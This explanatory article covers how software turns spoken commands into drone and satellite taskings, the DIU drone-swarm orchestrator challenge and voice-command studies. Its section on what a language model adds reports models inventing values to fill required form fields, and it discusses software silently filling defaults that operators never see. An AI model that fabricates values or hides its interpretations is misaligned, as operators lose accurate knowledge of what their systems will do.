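# Translating natural-language commands into drone and sensor taskings

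## From a spoken instruction to a machine tasking

Drones, satellites and other remote sensors take structured orders, such as a position in coordinates, a camera mode and a start time. People mostly give orders in sentences, which software can now translate into this structured form. Academic groups have built prototypes that send out several drones in response to a single sentence, and the US military is pursuing the same idea in its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme.

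A typical command to such software is "Watch the compound north of the road." The operator is the person who gives the command, whatever their rank or job. A compound is a group of buildings inside a wall. The software must turn the command into a tasking, a machine-readable order that specifies the action, the place, the asset (the particular aircraft or satellite), the sensor and the time.

"Tasking" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) lists five processes (task, collect, process, exploit, disseminate), and its "task" covers receiving a request, planning, and allocating sensors to it. The Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC), which writes technical standards for map and sensor data, uses the word much more narrowly. In its standard, tasking is "parameterizing" a device, which means giving it values for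 the settings it accepts. The translation starts with the kind of request the ministry describes and has to produce a list of values for the device's settings.

### The steps

If the operator speaks, a speech recogniser first converts the words to text. The later steps usually have only that text to work from. If it contains "compound" where the operator said "compounds", the command refers to one group of buildings instead of several, and the later steps cannot detect the error.

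Next the program identifies the action. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (Chen, Que and colleagues, 2025) reviews 74 papers on language models in drones (UAVs, unmanned aerial vehicles), about a third of which involve this kind of parsing. Its example, "Fly over the west side of the bridge and take a photo", splits into an action, a target location and a mission type. "Watch" is harder than "take a photo", because a drone can watch by circling at a distance, hovering, or flying past every ten minutes. Some systems, including the drone agent in *PEACE* (2026), write the result as a typed plan, which is a list of actions from a fixed menu, each with parameters that software can check before execution.

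The next step is grounding, which links words to the particular places, objects, machines and times they stand for. "The compound north of the road" is a referring expression, a phrase that picks something out. Its referent is the actual compound the speaker has in mind, which the program must find from the expression. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of drones that follow verbal instructions, calls the ambiguity of those instructions a primary challenge.

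The program also needs coordinates. For a named place, it can get them by geocoding, which turns a place name, address or description into coordinates, often using a gazetteer, a database of place names and their coordinates. No gazetteer has an entry for "the compound north of the road", so the program has to look at a map or aerial picture. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. The operator types a sentence such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire", which doesn't give a location. A language model at the ground station sends an aerial map to a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text. The vision-language model returns one point for each building, but an even spread of points for a lake or forest, since a single point would not cover the whole area. Ordinary code converts the points from the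 model's 1,000 by 1,000 grid to positions on the map. In an early prototype, the language model wrote the dispatch code itself, and once that code rescaled the coordinates without notice, which shifted every route. The group replaced the generated code with a fixed tool.

The next step is to choose the asset and the sensor. The same system splits the points among the available drones to keep the longest route short, because the mission lasts until the last drone is home. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), the program extracts "take pictures" from a command about a kitchen and bedrooms, then calls a function that switches on an RGB (ordinary colour) camera, although none of the extracted keywords refers to colour. This unstated choice of sensor hardly matters in a lit house but is very important for a compound at night.

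The tasking also needs a start, a duration and some rule for reporting. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a program that turned a search-and-rescue instruction with a time limit into a formula in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over stretches of time. The formula required the drone to stay out of every no-fly zone from second 0 to second 60 and to visit each search area at least once in those 60 seconds, in any order. A real drone then flew the mission. A no-fly zone can also be set in the vehicle's own software as a geofence, a boundary on the map that the software prevents the vehicle from crossing.

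In the last step, the machine executes the tasking. Just before that, the system can give a read-back, which repeats the order, or the system's interpretation of it, so that the person who gave it can correct it. Sautenkov and colleagues show the operator the chosen points on a map before the drones leave. In 255 simulated missions, the drones found the staged fire, collision or oil spill 244 times. In five of the eleven failures, the model had put no point near the incident, so the drones flew sound routes that missed it. The group ran no trials with operators, so it is unknown whether a person would have noticed the gap on the map.

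*Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that take camera images and an instruction like "fly to the red building" and output motion directly. A drone controlled this way can fly without a written tasking, which leaves the operator nothing to read before it moves.

### The fields of the tasking

Here is what a tasking for the compound would need, set against the seven words of the command.

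| Field | What "watch the compound north of the road" gives | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Observe | Supplied |
| Target | A description of one compound | Supplied |
| Coordinates | Follow from the description, if it fits exactly one compound | Implied |
| Type of sensor | Something that makes pictures | Implied |
| Start | Now, presumably | Implied |
| Area to cover | Inside the walls only, or the approaches too? | Open |
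| Asset | Any drone or satellite within reach | Open |
| Sensor setting | Colour or thermal, wide or zoomed in | Open |
| Height and viewing angle | Nothing | Open |
| End | Nothing, though "watch" suggests more than one picture | Open |
| Reporting | What is worth reporting, and to whom | Open |
| Limits | No-fly areas, minimum height | Open |

The spoken instruction supplies two of the twelve fields. A human colleague would infer most of the others from the situation and ask about one or two.

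Satellite companies differ in how they handle fields that a customer leaves blank. Planet's *Tasking API*, through which customers order pictures from its satellites, accepts an order with only a name and a single point. In the documentation's example, the returned order covers a 5 by 5 km square around the point, starts immediately, ends 30 days later, and requires the satellite to be between 60 and 90 degrees above the horizon. *Tasking Parameters*, from the satellite company Maxar, lists the start and end times as required, with no defaults, so the customer has to choose them.

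A 25-square-kilometre Planet image would cover the compound and its surroundings, so an error of a few hundred metres in the point would do no harm, but the image might arrive four weeks late. A drone could deliver pictures sooner, but the same error could make it miss the compound.

### Two roads and three compounds

Suppose a map two kilometres square, with positions in metres east and north of its south-west corner. Two roads cross it from west to east, a paved road 1,000 m up from the bottom edge and a dirt track 1,500 m up. There are three compounds:

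- A, at (600, 1,200), lies between the two roads.
- B, at (1,400, 1,700), lies north of both.
- C, at (1,000, 700), lies south of both.

A and B are both north of the paved road, but only B is north of the track. The word "the" in "the compound" suggests that exactly one compound fits, which favours reading "the road" as the track and therefore choosing B. However, most people would probably take "the road" to mean the paved one and "the compound" to mean the nearest on that side, which gives A. A programmer could defend either rule.

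All of this assumes that "north" means compass north. A direction word only has a meaning within a reference frame, the coordinate system the speaker uses. Levinson (1996) distinguishes three frames in *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question*. In an intrinsic frame, the direction comes from the object itself ("the boy is at the front of the truck"). In a relative frame, it comes from the viewer, so a boy to the left of a tree is to its right for someone on the other side. In an absolute frame, it comes from fixed bearings such as north and south, so Levelt's (1996) example of a ball "north of" a chair stays true wherever the speaker stands.

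"North" should be a safe word, but the operator has to work it out from what they see. Levinson and his colleagues had people memorise a line of toy animals on one table, then turn 180 degrees and rebuild the line on another. Of the Dutch participants, 95% consistently kept the animals' left-right direction. Of the speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language that uses fixed bearings where Dutch and English use left and right, 75% consistently kept the compass direction. Levinson adds that people cannot easily convert a layout from one frame of reference to another. An English-speaking operator who remembers the compound as "on the far side of the road" has to make that conversion before saying "north", and has to know which way they were facing.

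Two slips are easy to imagine. An observer on the ground stands between the roads, faces south without realising it, and says "north" for "straight ahead". Or the operator watches a screen that puts the drone's direction of flight at the top, the drone is flying south, and the operator says "north" for "up", as one would on a paper map. The readings then come out like this:

| "North" stands for | "The road" is the paved road | "The road" is the dirt track |
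|---|---|---|
| Compass north | A or B | B |
| Straight ahead, for an observer between the roads facing south | C | None, since the track is behind them |
| The top of the screen, with the drone flying south | C | A or C |

That makes seven readings, and every compound appears in at least two of them. If the drone were flying west, both roads would run vertically on the screen, and "above the road" would match nothing.

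The software can make the same mistake. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AlloEgo-VLM*, use the request "Find the plant right of the sofa", where the sofa faces the camera, so its own right is on the viewer's left. Vision-language models tend to answer from the viewer's side and pick the wrong plant. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2025) tested 28 language models on compass questions in text, and even the reasoning models got some wrong. Newer models may well do better, but skill with compass directions does not help when the operator said "north" but meant "up". People switch between frames, as *From Speech-to-Spatial* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work, and mismatches cause misunderstandings between humans as well.

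### Ambiguity, missing values and silent defaults

Referential ambiguity occurs when a referring expression fits more than one thing. On the invented map, "the compound north of the road" fits both A and B if "north" means compass north and "the road" means the paved road. The program might choose A because it is nearer when the operator meant B. The two compounds are about 940 m apart, and the simulated drones in UAV-SwarmAgent have a camera view about 170 m wide on the ground. With a similar view, a drone sent to A would not show B. The operator would see a walled compound, as requested, and might not notice the mistake.

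An underspecified command leaves out something the machine needs to act. "Watch the compound," for example, has no end time. Perhaps the operator wants it watched until dawn, when a patrol arrives. The program can ask for the end time, refuse the command, or choose a time itself.

A silent default is a value the system fills in without showing the operator. Suppose the operator gives no end time and the program fills in 20 minutes. The drone flies home after 20 minutes, but the operator, who never saw the number, believes the compound is still under observation. Commands normally have gaps like this, and the program caused the error by hiding the value it filled in. Planet's default window of 30 days is not silent, because it appears in the reply. It would become silent if a chat program ordered from Planet on the customer's behalf and reported only that it had placed the order.

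The model can copy these values from an unrelated tool. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a request about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch. The user named no channel, and Gemma, a language model from Google, filled in "xqc". That name appeared only once in the model's input, as the default for a different tool. When the researchers changed that default, "xqc" disappeared from the answer. Because "xqc" is also the name of a famous streamer, the value looked like a deliberate choice, and an automated investigator mistook it for one even though it had extra explanations of the model's behaviour. In a drone tasking, a flying height copied from the wrong tool would look just as reasonable.

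These errors may all go undetected, because the machine checks whether a task's values are permitted, not whether they match what the user meant. Under the OGC standard, the server creates a task if its values conform to what the device accepts. The standard's example is a lamp that accepts "on" or "off" and a colour code. Red passes the check even if the user wanted green. Planet's documentation gives an example batch of three orders, one of them at longitude 181. The status report counts one failure, presumably that order, since longitudes stop at 180. An order at longitude 18.1 would have gone through. Similarly, compound A is a real point, within range and outside any geofence, and 20 minutes is a permitted duration. The finished tasking contains one pair of coordinates and no record that B was a candidate.

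### What a language model adds

A menu or a set of fixed command words restricts the operator to what the programmers foresaw. That is tiresome, but a phrase outside the list produces an error message, and an empty box on a form stays visibly empty. A language model accepts any phrasing and nearly always returns a complete answer, even if it has to invent part of it. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how often this happens. Usman gave thirteen models a social-media post with its number of likes and replies but none of the replies' text, and asked what people were saying. Answering in prose, GPT-5.5 made something up in 2% of trials. When it had to fill in a form with a required field for the mood of the replies, it made something up in all 40 trials, and ten of the thirteen models did so every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 always refused to fill in the form, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 39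 of 53 trials. Later models may behave differently. Adding an "insufficient evidence" option to the form stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing answers, but the nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still did so in 60 to 100% of trials. In a second test, on customer calls with no transcript, GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list and invented it in all 20 cases. It never invented a quotation, because in a free-text box it could write that no quote was available. A tasking has few free-text boxes, since the asset and the camera mode come from lists and the duration is a number.

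## The US Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme and the Fury demonstration, 2026

The US military wants software that turns one person's sentence into taskings for a mixed fleet of air, ground and sea vehicles. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, offered up to $100 million in prizes for it. DIU runs the challenge with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a part of US Special Operations Command that continues Replicator, an earlier plan to produce thousands of expendable drones. DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) defines the "orchestrator" as a layer of technology that translates a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic input into machine execution". Haptic input means touch, such as a tap on a map.

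### How the challenge works and where it stands

Companies had until 25 January to apply. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*, the guidance to industry gave each selected company ten days to be ready for its first test. The challenge consists of "sprints", each on a harder part of the problem, and a vendor that fails to complete one does not enter the next. DIU selects vendors only before the first sprint. Manson's *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* describes a six-month schedule in five phases. The first phase involves only software, and later phases add real vehicles and work on "target-related awareness and sharing".

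DIU's announcement gives no pass mark for any sprint. A sprint could test whether the vehicles carry out the tasking or whether the tasking matches what the commander meant. A vendor could do very well on the first test with software that often picks the wrong compound. The second test requires the testers to write down the intended place before the commander speaks.

Most public information about the competitors comes from anonymous sources. Manson reports that Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI were among a handful of companies the Pentagon selected, and that they would work on the entire project together. Google was also selected but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports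 that Anthropic had also submitted a proposal.

The six-month challenge began in January, so it was due to end in the summer. On 19 November the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced that it had "advanced" the programme, but it named no winner (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). A team under Major Zack Laser leads the work, and the department will publish the results when the challenge is complete. Ten months after the launch, outsiders still have no figures on how well any of the software interprets commands.

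In July the department also put all its unmanned systems under a single manager who reports to the deputy secretary. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, traces the move to a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, whom the department quoted in November, is chief operating officer for both that manager and Project Agincourt. On 2 December Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Project Agincourt's leaders had set deadlines for a new autonomous warfare command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Responsibility for the orchestrator may therefore move to another organisation before anyone publishes a result.

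### The case for plain language

The sponsors' argument starts with a shortage of people. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* points out that commanders can't spare troops to fly one drone each, as Ukrainian units do. With one pilot per vehicle, buying more vehicles also means training more pilots. An orchestrator would let one person direct many vehicles, and Breaking Defense describes the goal as letting ordinary servicemembers do this without special training.

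Speech suits commanding autonomous vehicles because, as Breaking Defense notes, most people talk faster than they type, and troops in combat want their hands free and their eyes on their surroundings. Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, the director of DAWG, says commanders already give orders in language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", and he does not want them "clicking through menus or programming behaviors" to direct a machine.

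The idea of commanding robots in natural language predates today's language models. Strachan's *Team Players* describes the US Army's Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface, which used statistical classifiers to infer what a soldier wanted from a robot and was meant to hold a two-way conversation.

The sample commands that DIU has given vary widely in how much they leave the software to interpret. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" names five numbered vehicles and a standard formation, so it leaves little open except the spacing. Another tells the vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait unless a threat crosses "Line Bravo". The software can easily identify the line if somebody has drawn it on the map, but it is much harder to decide which boats or vehicles count as a threat, possibly hours after the operator spoke. A third, which Strachan quotes, is "Shadow that vessel at twenty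 kilometers and avoid radar exposure". On its own, "that vessel" could mean any ship in sight, but the operator can make the meaning clear by tapping a ship on the screen while speaking. This is a good argument for the touch input in DIU's request, which gets much less attention than the voice input.

Donovan's condition is that the human, whom he calls "the ethical decision maker", must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". The "why" has to include how the software interpreted the command, for example "I took 'the road' to mean the paved one, and A is the nearest compound north of it". Without that explanation, on the invented map from the previous section, an operator who meant compound B while the drone circled compound A would wrongly think that it was doing what they asked.

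The condition is also hard to keep once the vehicles have left. DIU's guidance, as Breaking Defense quotes it, calls for the orchestrator to work with an intermittent connection and eventually with none. It requires the interface to give a realistic picture of communications and of what the vehicles do by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". This rule is sensible because an operator who wrongly believes a drone is connected may count on a correction that never arrives. But an accurate "no connection" sign doesn't show which compound the drone has chosen, so if the link may fail, the operator needs to see that choice before the drone leaves.

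### The truck 500 metres east of the airfield

In February 2026 Scout AI, a Californian company founded in 2024, demonstrated its orchestrator, Fury, with one ground vehicle and several drones on real terrain in Central California. In its press release, Scout AI also calls the product an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" but does not mention the DIU challenge. The mission was a staged strike on an empty test vehicle, though the same command wording could have sent a drone to take a photograph. The command, as *Wired* reported it, referred to a blue truck "500m East of the airfield" and ended by asking for confirmation.

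This referring expression is much better than "the compound north of the road" because it gives a colour, a distance, a compass direction and a landmark. The software still had a lot to determine.

| Part of the command | What the software had to settle | What Scout AI or the press has described |
|---|---|---|
| "the airfield" | Which airfield, and which point of it to measure from | Nothing |
| "500m East" | How far from that spot a truck may be and still count | Nothing |
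| "the blue truck" | What counts as blue and as a truck, and what to do if there are two or none | A drone identified the vehicle, by a method nobody has described |
| "send confirmation" | Confirmation of what, to whom and in what form | An assessment at the end of the mission |
| Vehicles (unstated) | Which ones to send, and in what roles | Fury assigned the roles |
| Time (unstated) | When to start and how long to search | Fury "manages timing" |

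An airfield can be two kilometres long, so a point 500 m east of its centre may be a kilometre from a point 500 m east of its fence. A truck can also drive off, so a description that fits it when the operator speaks may fit another truck, or none, when the drone arrives. A thermal camera shows heat, not paint colour, but New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* reports that Fury relies mainly on simple cameras, which would show colour in daylight.

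Scout AI (2026) describes how Fury carries out a command. The commander gives an instruction through a command interface, and Fury builds a mission plan and submits it for approval. Once the commander approves, Fury gives each vehicle its task in natural language, follows the mission and adjusts the plan as things change. It writes instructions for the vehicles' own control software in JSON, a standard text format for structured data, using the commands that each vehicle already accepts. TechSpot, drawing partly on *Wired*, adds that a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) does the planning, and models of around 10 billion parameters run on the ground vehicle and the drones.

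The large model turns the operator's sentence into a plan, then writes orders in English that the smaller models have to interpret. If the plan contains coordinates but the order to a drone reads "find the blue truck east of the airfield", the drone's model has to identify the truck again and may choose a different one from the one in the approved plan. Scout AI has not published the orders that Fury sent to the vehicles, so it is unclear whether they repeated the description or gave a position.

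In the company's account, the commander approves the plan before a drone identifies the target truck and Fury redirects the other drones. It seems, then, that no drone had seen the truck when the commander gave approval. The commander could approve the vehicles, the route and the search area, but not the particular truck, because the software had not yet picked one.

It is unclear whether anyone showed the commander a picture of the truck before the drones went on. Scout AI writes that Fury kept "a human operator in the loop for supervision", while TechSpot describes the final stage as running without real-time human intervention. Both can be true if the operator was watching a screen and could have stepped in but had no need to. NextGen Defense describes the company's video as showing Fury's interpretations at the sides of the picture, which suggests that the operator could read at least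 some of the software's conclusions. Neither the company's text nor the coverage describes what the plan looked like on the approval screen. It could have been a map with a marked point, a list of steps, or a sentence that repeated the command. A sentence would be the least useful, because "proceed to the blue truck 500 m east of the airfield" would read correctly even if Fury had identified the wrong airfield.

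"Send confirmation" doesn't fill this gap, because it comes after the action in the command and most people would read it as a request for a report once the job is done, not a read-back.

Running on real hardware, Fury reached the truck that Scout AI intended. This is good evidence that a language model can coordinate different kinds of vehicles from one sentence, but weak evidence that it can work out which object a command refers to. Scout AI arranged the site and the truck, and it has not reported a trial with a second blue truck or a second airfield nearby. With only one candidate in view, even a careless reading of the command would lead to the right truck. The company expected to need at least another year of development before deployment.

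### OpenAI's part in the challenge

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI had partnered with two of the companies in the challenge. Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions and would have no role in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or "targeting authority".

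Manson reports that Applied Intuition's bid limits OpenAI's contribution to a "mission control" element that converts voice and other instructions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that two existing partners had included OpenAI's open-source technology in their bids, and that OpenAI would ensure any use of its tools fits its usage policy. Some defence officials wanted this kind of limit for everyone, telling Bloomberg that it would be important to restrict generative AI to translation and not let it control how the drones behave.

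### Whether translation is a neutral step

There are good arguments for the officials' position. A model that only translates can't launch a drone, steer it or decide that a place is worth watching, which the commander has already decided. Staff officers have long done the same job. They read the order, find the place on a map and type in its position, and nobody would say that they command the mission. The model does this faster and produces a written result that a person or a program can inspect before anything moves. Keeping the model to this one step also contains its mistakes, since a separate planner, the flight software and the commander can each reject a bad tasking. And with a command like "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", two competent translators would write nearly the same thing.

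Translating a command into a tasking differs from translating it into another human language. If two compounds lie north of a road, an interpreter can put "the compound north of the road" into French and leave it just as ambiguous, and the listener can ask which one the speaker meant. A tasking can't stay ambiguous, because its coordinates field holds one position. Whatever fills in that field has to pick a compound, and that choice is a large part of what the operator was deciding.

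Later steps are unlikely to undo the translator's choice of compound. The flight software checks only that the position is permitted, and the person who approves the tasking sees no sign of the other compound. That person formally makes the decision, but the translator has already narrowed the options to one. Staff officers are not a good counterexample, because armies train them, hold them responsible for errors, and expect them to go back and ask when they find two compounds on the map.

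Strachan makes a similar point about the orchestrator. Robots need precise, unambiguous tasking, while language models "tend to fill in gaps and make assumptions", so a small difference in phrasing could change what the machines do. Researchers quoted by Defense One (2026) write that a drone following waypoints "cannot misinterpret an instruction", whereas an agentic system (software that plans and acts by itself) can. The person who chooses the waypoints can also misread an order, but the commander can hear that person hesitate or ask what they thought the order meant. The commander can't do this when the misreading happens inside software.

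I think the second argument is right for descriptions, and the first is right for numbered vehicles and lines already drawn on a map. The disagreement is mainly about what the operator sees.

Withholding targeting authority from a model determines who may give an order, but not who interprets what its words refer to. If two compounds fit the command and the software prompts the operator to pick one, the operator chooses which one the command means and the model only translates. If the software instead puts compound A's coordinates into a plan and the operator presses "approve", the model has made that choice. Bloomberg's reports don't specify which of these OpenAI's "mission control" would do.

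### What Directive 3000.09 asks of the interface

The main relevant US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Defense One notes that requiring human judgment is not quite the same as requiring a human to approve each action.

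The 2023 edition requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that gives them feedback on the system's status, and that provides clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires a system that can't complete an engagement within the time and area the commander and operator intended to stop or get further input from the operator.

None of the three interface requirements mentions how the system has interpreted a command. The requirement on system status could be read to include which truck the software matched to the commander's words, but a developer could also meet it with battery levels, positions and a connection light. The clause about the intended area comes closer, but it only helps if the software has identified that area correctly. If the software matched "the airfield" to the wrong place, the system would register as inside the intended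 area while operating there.

The directive also assumes trained operators, while Breaking Defense describes a programme for servicemembers without special training. Someone who has never filled in a tasking by hand is less likely to notice that a value is missing.

It is unclear whether the department has changed these rules in 2026. In June President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In July *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still argued for an update to the definitions, which suggests that the old ones were in effect at that point. In any case, the directive covers only weapon systems, so its interface rules would not apply to an operator's command sending an unarmed drone to watch a compound.

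## Recognising the spoken command: a 2026 test with multiple drones

The Pentagon's challenge has yet to yield public results, but researchers at Mälardalen University in Sweden published a test of a similar system in November 2026. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues tested software meant to let one person direct several drones by voice. At its best, the software got both the action and the drone right in about 70% of commands.

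A small language model has few enough parameters to run on a local computer instead of in a data centre. This is useful for drones because their link to a data centre may fail.

### From sound to a decision

The small language model takes the speech recogniser's text and returns the intent (the action the operator wants, such as "survey" or "zoom"), the drone addressed, any parameters, and a confidence score. The paper calls the addressed drone the "target", which is easy to confuse with the place the drone should watch.

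The software then executes the command if the score is high, asks the operator to confirm it if the score is middling, and asks them to repeat it if the score is low. Critical commands need confirmation whatever the score.

The paper gives no threshold values, so suppose the software executes a command at a confidence of 0.85 or above, asks for a repeat below 0.60, and asks for confirmation in between. The operator says "Drone two, show feed" to see that drone's camera picture. The recogniser transcribes this as "Drone tool, Sophie" (both errors come from the test logs). No drone is called "tool" and no command is called "Sophie", so the language model picks the closest valid entries, drone 2 and "show feed", and reports a confidence of 0.92. Subtracting the paper's smallest confidence penalty, 0.1, for the corrected words leaves 0.82. The software asks "Drone two, show feed?" and the operator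 says yes.

If the model had reported 0.97 for the same guess, the penalty would have left 0.87, and the software would have acted without asking.

### The test and its results

The researchers generated the commands with a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds sentences by choosing each part at random with fixed odds. They left out the addressee in 15% of commands, as a busy operator might. Text-to-speech software read the commands in 14 voices with 11 accents, and the researchers tested both clean and noisy audio.

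The researchers ran 10,000 iterations and compared the system with and without "phonetic adjustment", which tells the language model to consider that a word in the text may stand for one that sounds similar.

| Audio | Sound-alike correction | Intent right | Drone right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | No | 76.01% | 51.27% | 42.47% |
| Noisy | Yes | 84.64% | 70.43% | 62.85% |
| Clean | No | 84.84% | 57.43% | 50.56% |
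| Clean | Yes | 91.50% | 75.41% | 70.48% |

Correction adds about 20 points on both noisy and clean audio, while removing the noise adds only about 8, so noise is not the system's main problem.

The system gets the drone wrong much more often than the action. Getting the action right is hardly any evidence that it got the drone right. In clean audio with correction, it identified the right drone in 77% of the commands where it got the action right, compared with 75% of all commands. An operator who asks for a zoom and sees a camera zoom in still has to check which drone the camera is on. These figures leave out parameters, such as a new altitude, so the share of completely correct commands may be even lower.

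### Sound-alikes and lost words

Many of the errors involve words that sound the same. The recogniser wrote "won" for "one", "to" or "too" for "two", "for" for "four" and "read" for "red". These words can't be told apart by sound, so the recogniser has to choose between them by what usually appears in ordinary English, where "drone two" is a rare phrase. Operators address drones by number or colour, which is why the recogniser so often got the drone wrong, even in clean audio.

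Other errors change the sound. "Drone" came out as "drown", "room" and "drum", among others. "Waypoint" became "eight point", which adds a number the speaker never said.

"Zoom" was by far the worst-recognised intent. Its pronunciation varies between accents, and it resembles common words such as "soon" and "zone". The recogniser once ran "four" and "zoom" together, turning "Drone four, zoom" into "Drone person". That text lacks both the drone's number and the action, so the only sensible response is to ask for a repeat. "Altitude", a longer word that sounds like few others, was almost always recognised correctly, even in noise. Renaming the worst commands would be a simple remedy, but operators would have to remember the new words, which takes away some of the benefit of plain language.

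### Abort or suspend

Some commands fail even when the recogniser transcribes every word correctly. Ameri and colleagues report that their system has difficulty distinguishing "abort", which ends the mission and makes the drone return or land, from "suspend", which pauses the task and makes the drone hover in place. If the operator says "halt" or "stop what you are doing", the model may choose either command.

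Suppose a drone is watching a compound and the operator wants it to hold still while a helicopter passes. If the model outputs "abort", the drone flies home or lands, and the operator loses sight of the compound. If the operator instead wants the drone to leave the area and the model outputs "suspend", the drone stays in the helicopter's way.

The researchers propose adding exact definitions of the two commands and some worked examples to the model's prompt. This would make the model more consistent, but it can't show which command the operator meant, and an operator who has never read the prompt won't know that "halt" means "land". Asking the operator "Return home, or hover?" would settle it, but the drone would have to do something during the few seconds that takes.

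Mandatory confirmation depends on the intent the model chooses. If "abort" counts as critical and the model chooses it by mistake, the software asks first and the operator can say no. But if the operator wants to abort and the model chooses "suspend", the software may treat this as an ordinary command and execute it without asking.

### Correcting by guessing

The correction step repairs the text by guessing from context. With a short list of drones and commands, most guesses are good, since "Sophie" almost certainly means "show feed". But the step can also turn a garbled phrase into a valid command that the operator never gave.

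An operator might say "Move the drone to waypoint three" and forget to specify which drone. Even if the recogniser transcribes the command perfectly, a model that has to allow for "to" meaning "two" may read it as "Move drone two to waypoint three". Drone 2 would then leave whatever it was watching, and the tasking would look as if the operator had asked for it.

The 20-point gain in the test is the share of commands that correction repaired minus the share it broke. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, measured repairs and breakages separately on Russian and English speech. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, correct another recogniser's transcripts without hearing the audio. Depending on the material, it introduced errors into 4% to 18% of the transcripts that had been entirely correct. In one medical dictation,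 the recogniser wrote "oxyconosol" for oxiconazole, an antifungal drug, and the model changed it to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. A reader might have stopped to check the nonsense word but would not have questioned the real drug name.

These figures don't carry over directly to drone commands. The transcripts used a much larger vocabulary, some of the changes only affected spelling, and Voxtral, a second model that rarely edits, didn't show the same pattern.

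When Gemini also received the audio, it introduced errors into only 3% to 7% of the correct transcripts, though the researchers had to word the instructions differently, so the audio may not explain the whole drop. *End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users* (Henry, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) removes the transcript. Its model maps speech directly to one of seven drone commands and got 93% of explicit French commands right, against 79% for a system that transcribed first. Its mistakes included taking "à gauche" (to the left) for "up", apparently because the speaker's vowel resembled the one in "haut". The operator also has no text to check.

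A third option is to give the corrector the transcript along with the recogniser's confidence in it. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025), a corrector given this information tried to change 75% of the low-confidence sentences in one set of recordings and only 20% of the high-confidence ones. Across three sets, it made 1% to 5% of the high-confidence sentences worse. Confidence may help less with homophones, because "too" can fit the sound perfectly and get a high score even when it is the wrong word.

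### Accents and synthetic voices

Correction improved intent recognition for every accent. The gains were mostly between 3 and 11 points in clean audio. In noise, many were above 10, and the largest was 15.8, for Jamaican English. Accents with low initial scores, such as Indian and South African English, tended to gain more than American and Canadian English, which started high. The four largest gains in noise were all for female voices.

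It is hard to know whether accent or sex caused these differences, because each combination of the two has only one voice. For example, correction widened the gap between the two voices with Indian accents, adding 11.8 points to the woman's initial 70.7% and 6.8 points to the man's initial 60.5%.

The cloning software can also produce differences that look like accent effects. In *RVCBench* (2026), a benchmark for voice cloning, a recogniser got 34% of words wrong in one cloning model's speech for the accent labelled "British" and 8% for the one labelled "English". The two labels describe nearly the same accent, and "British" had a single speaker, so the gap probably comes more from the particular voices than from accent.

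Some of the synthetic speech in the drone test was hard even for people to understand. Ameri and colleagues defend keeping it because real operators mumble, eat and talk over noise. Synthetic speech can also be too easy to understand. *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that Mandarin listeners rated voice clones as easier to understand than the original speakers, and that the gain was larger for heavily accented speakers. If cloning weakens accents, a test with cloned voices will underestimate the trouble that accented operators have.

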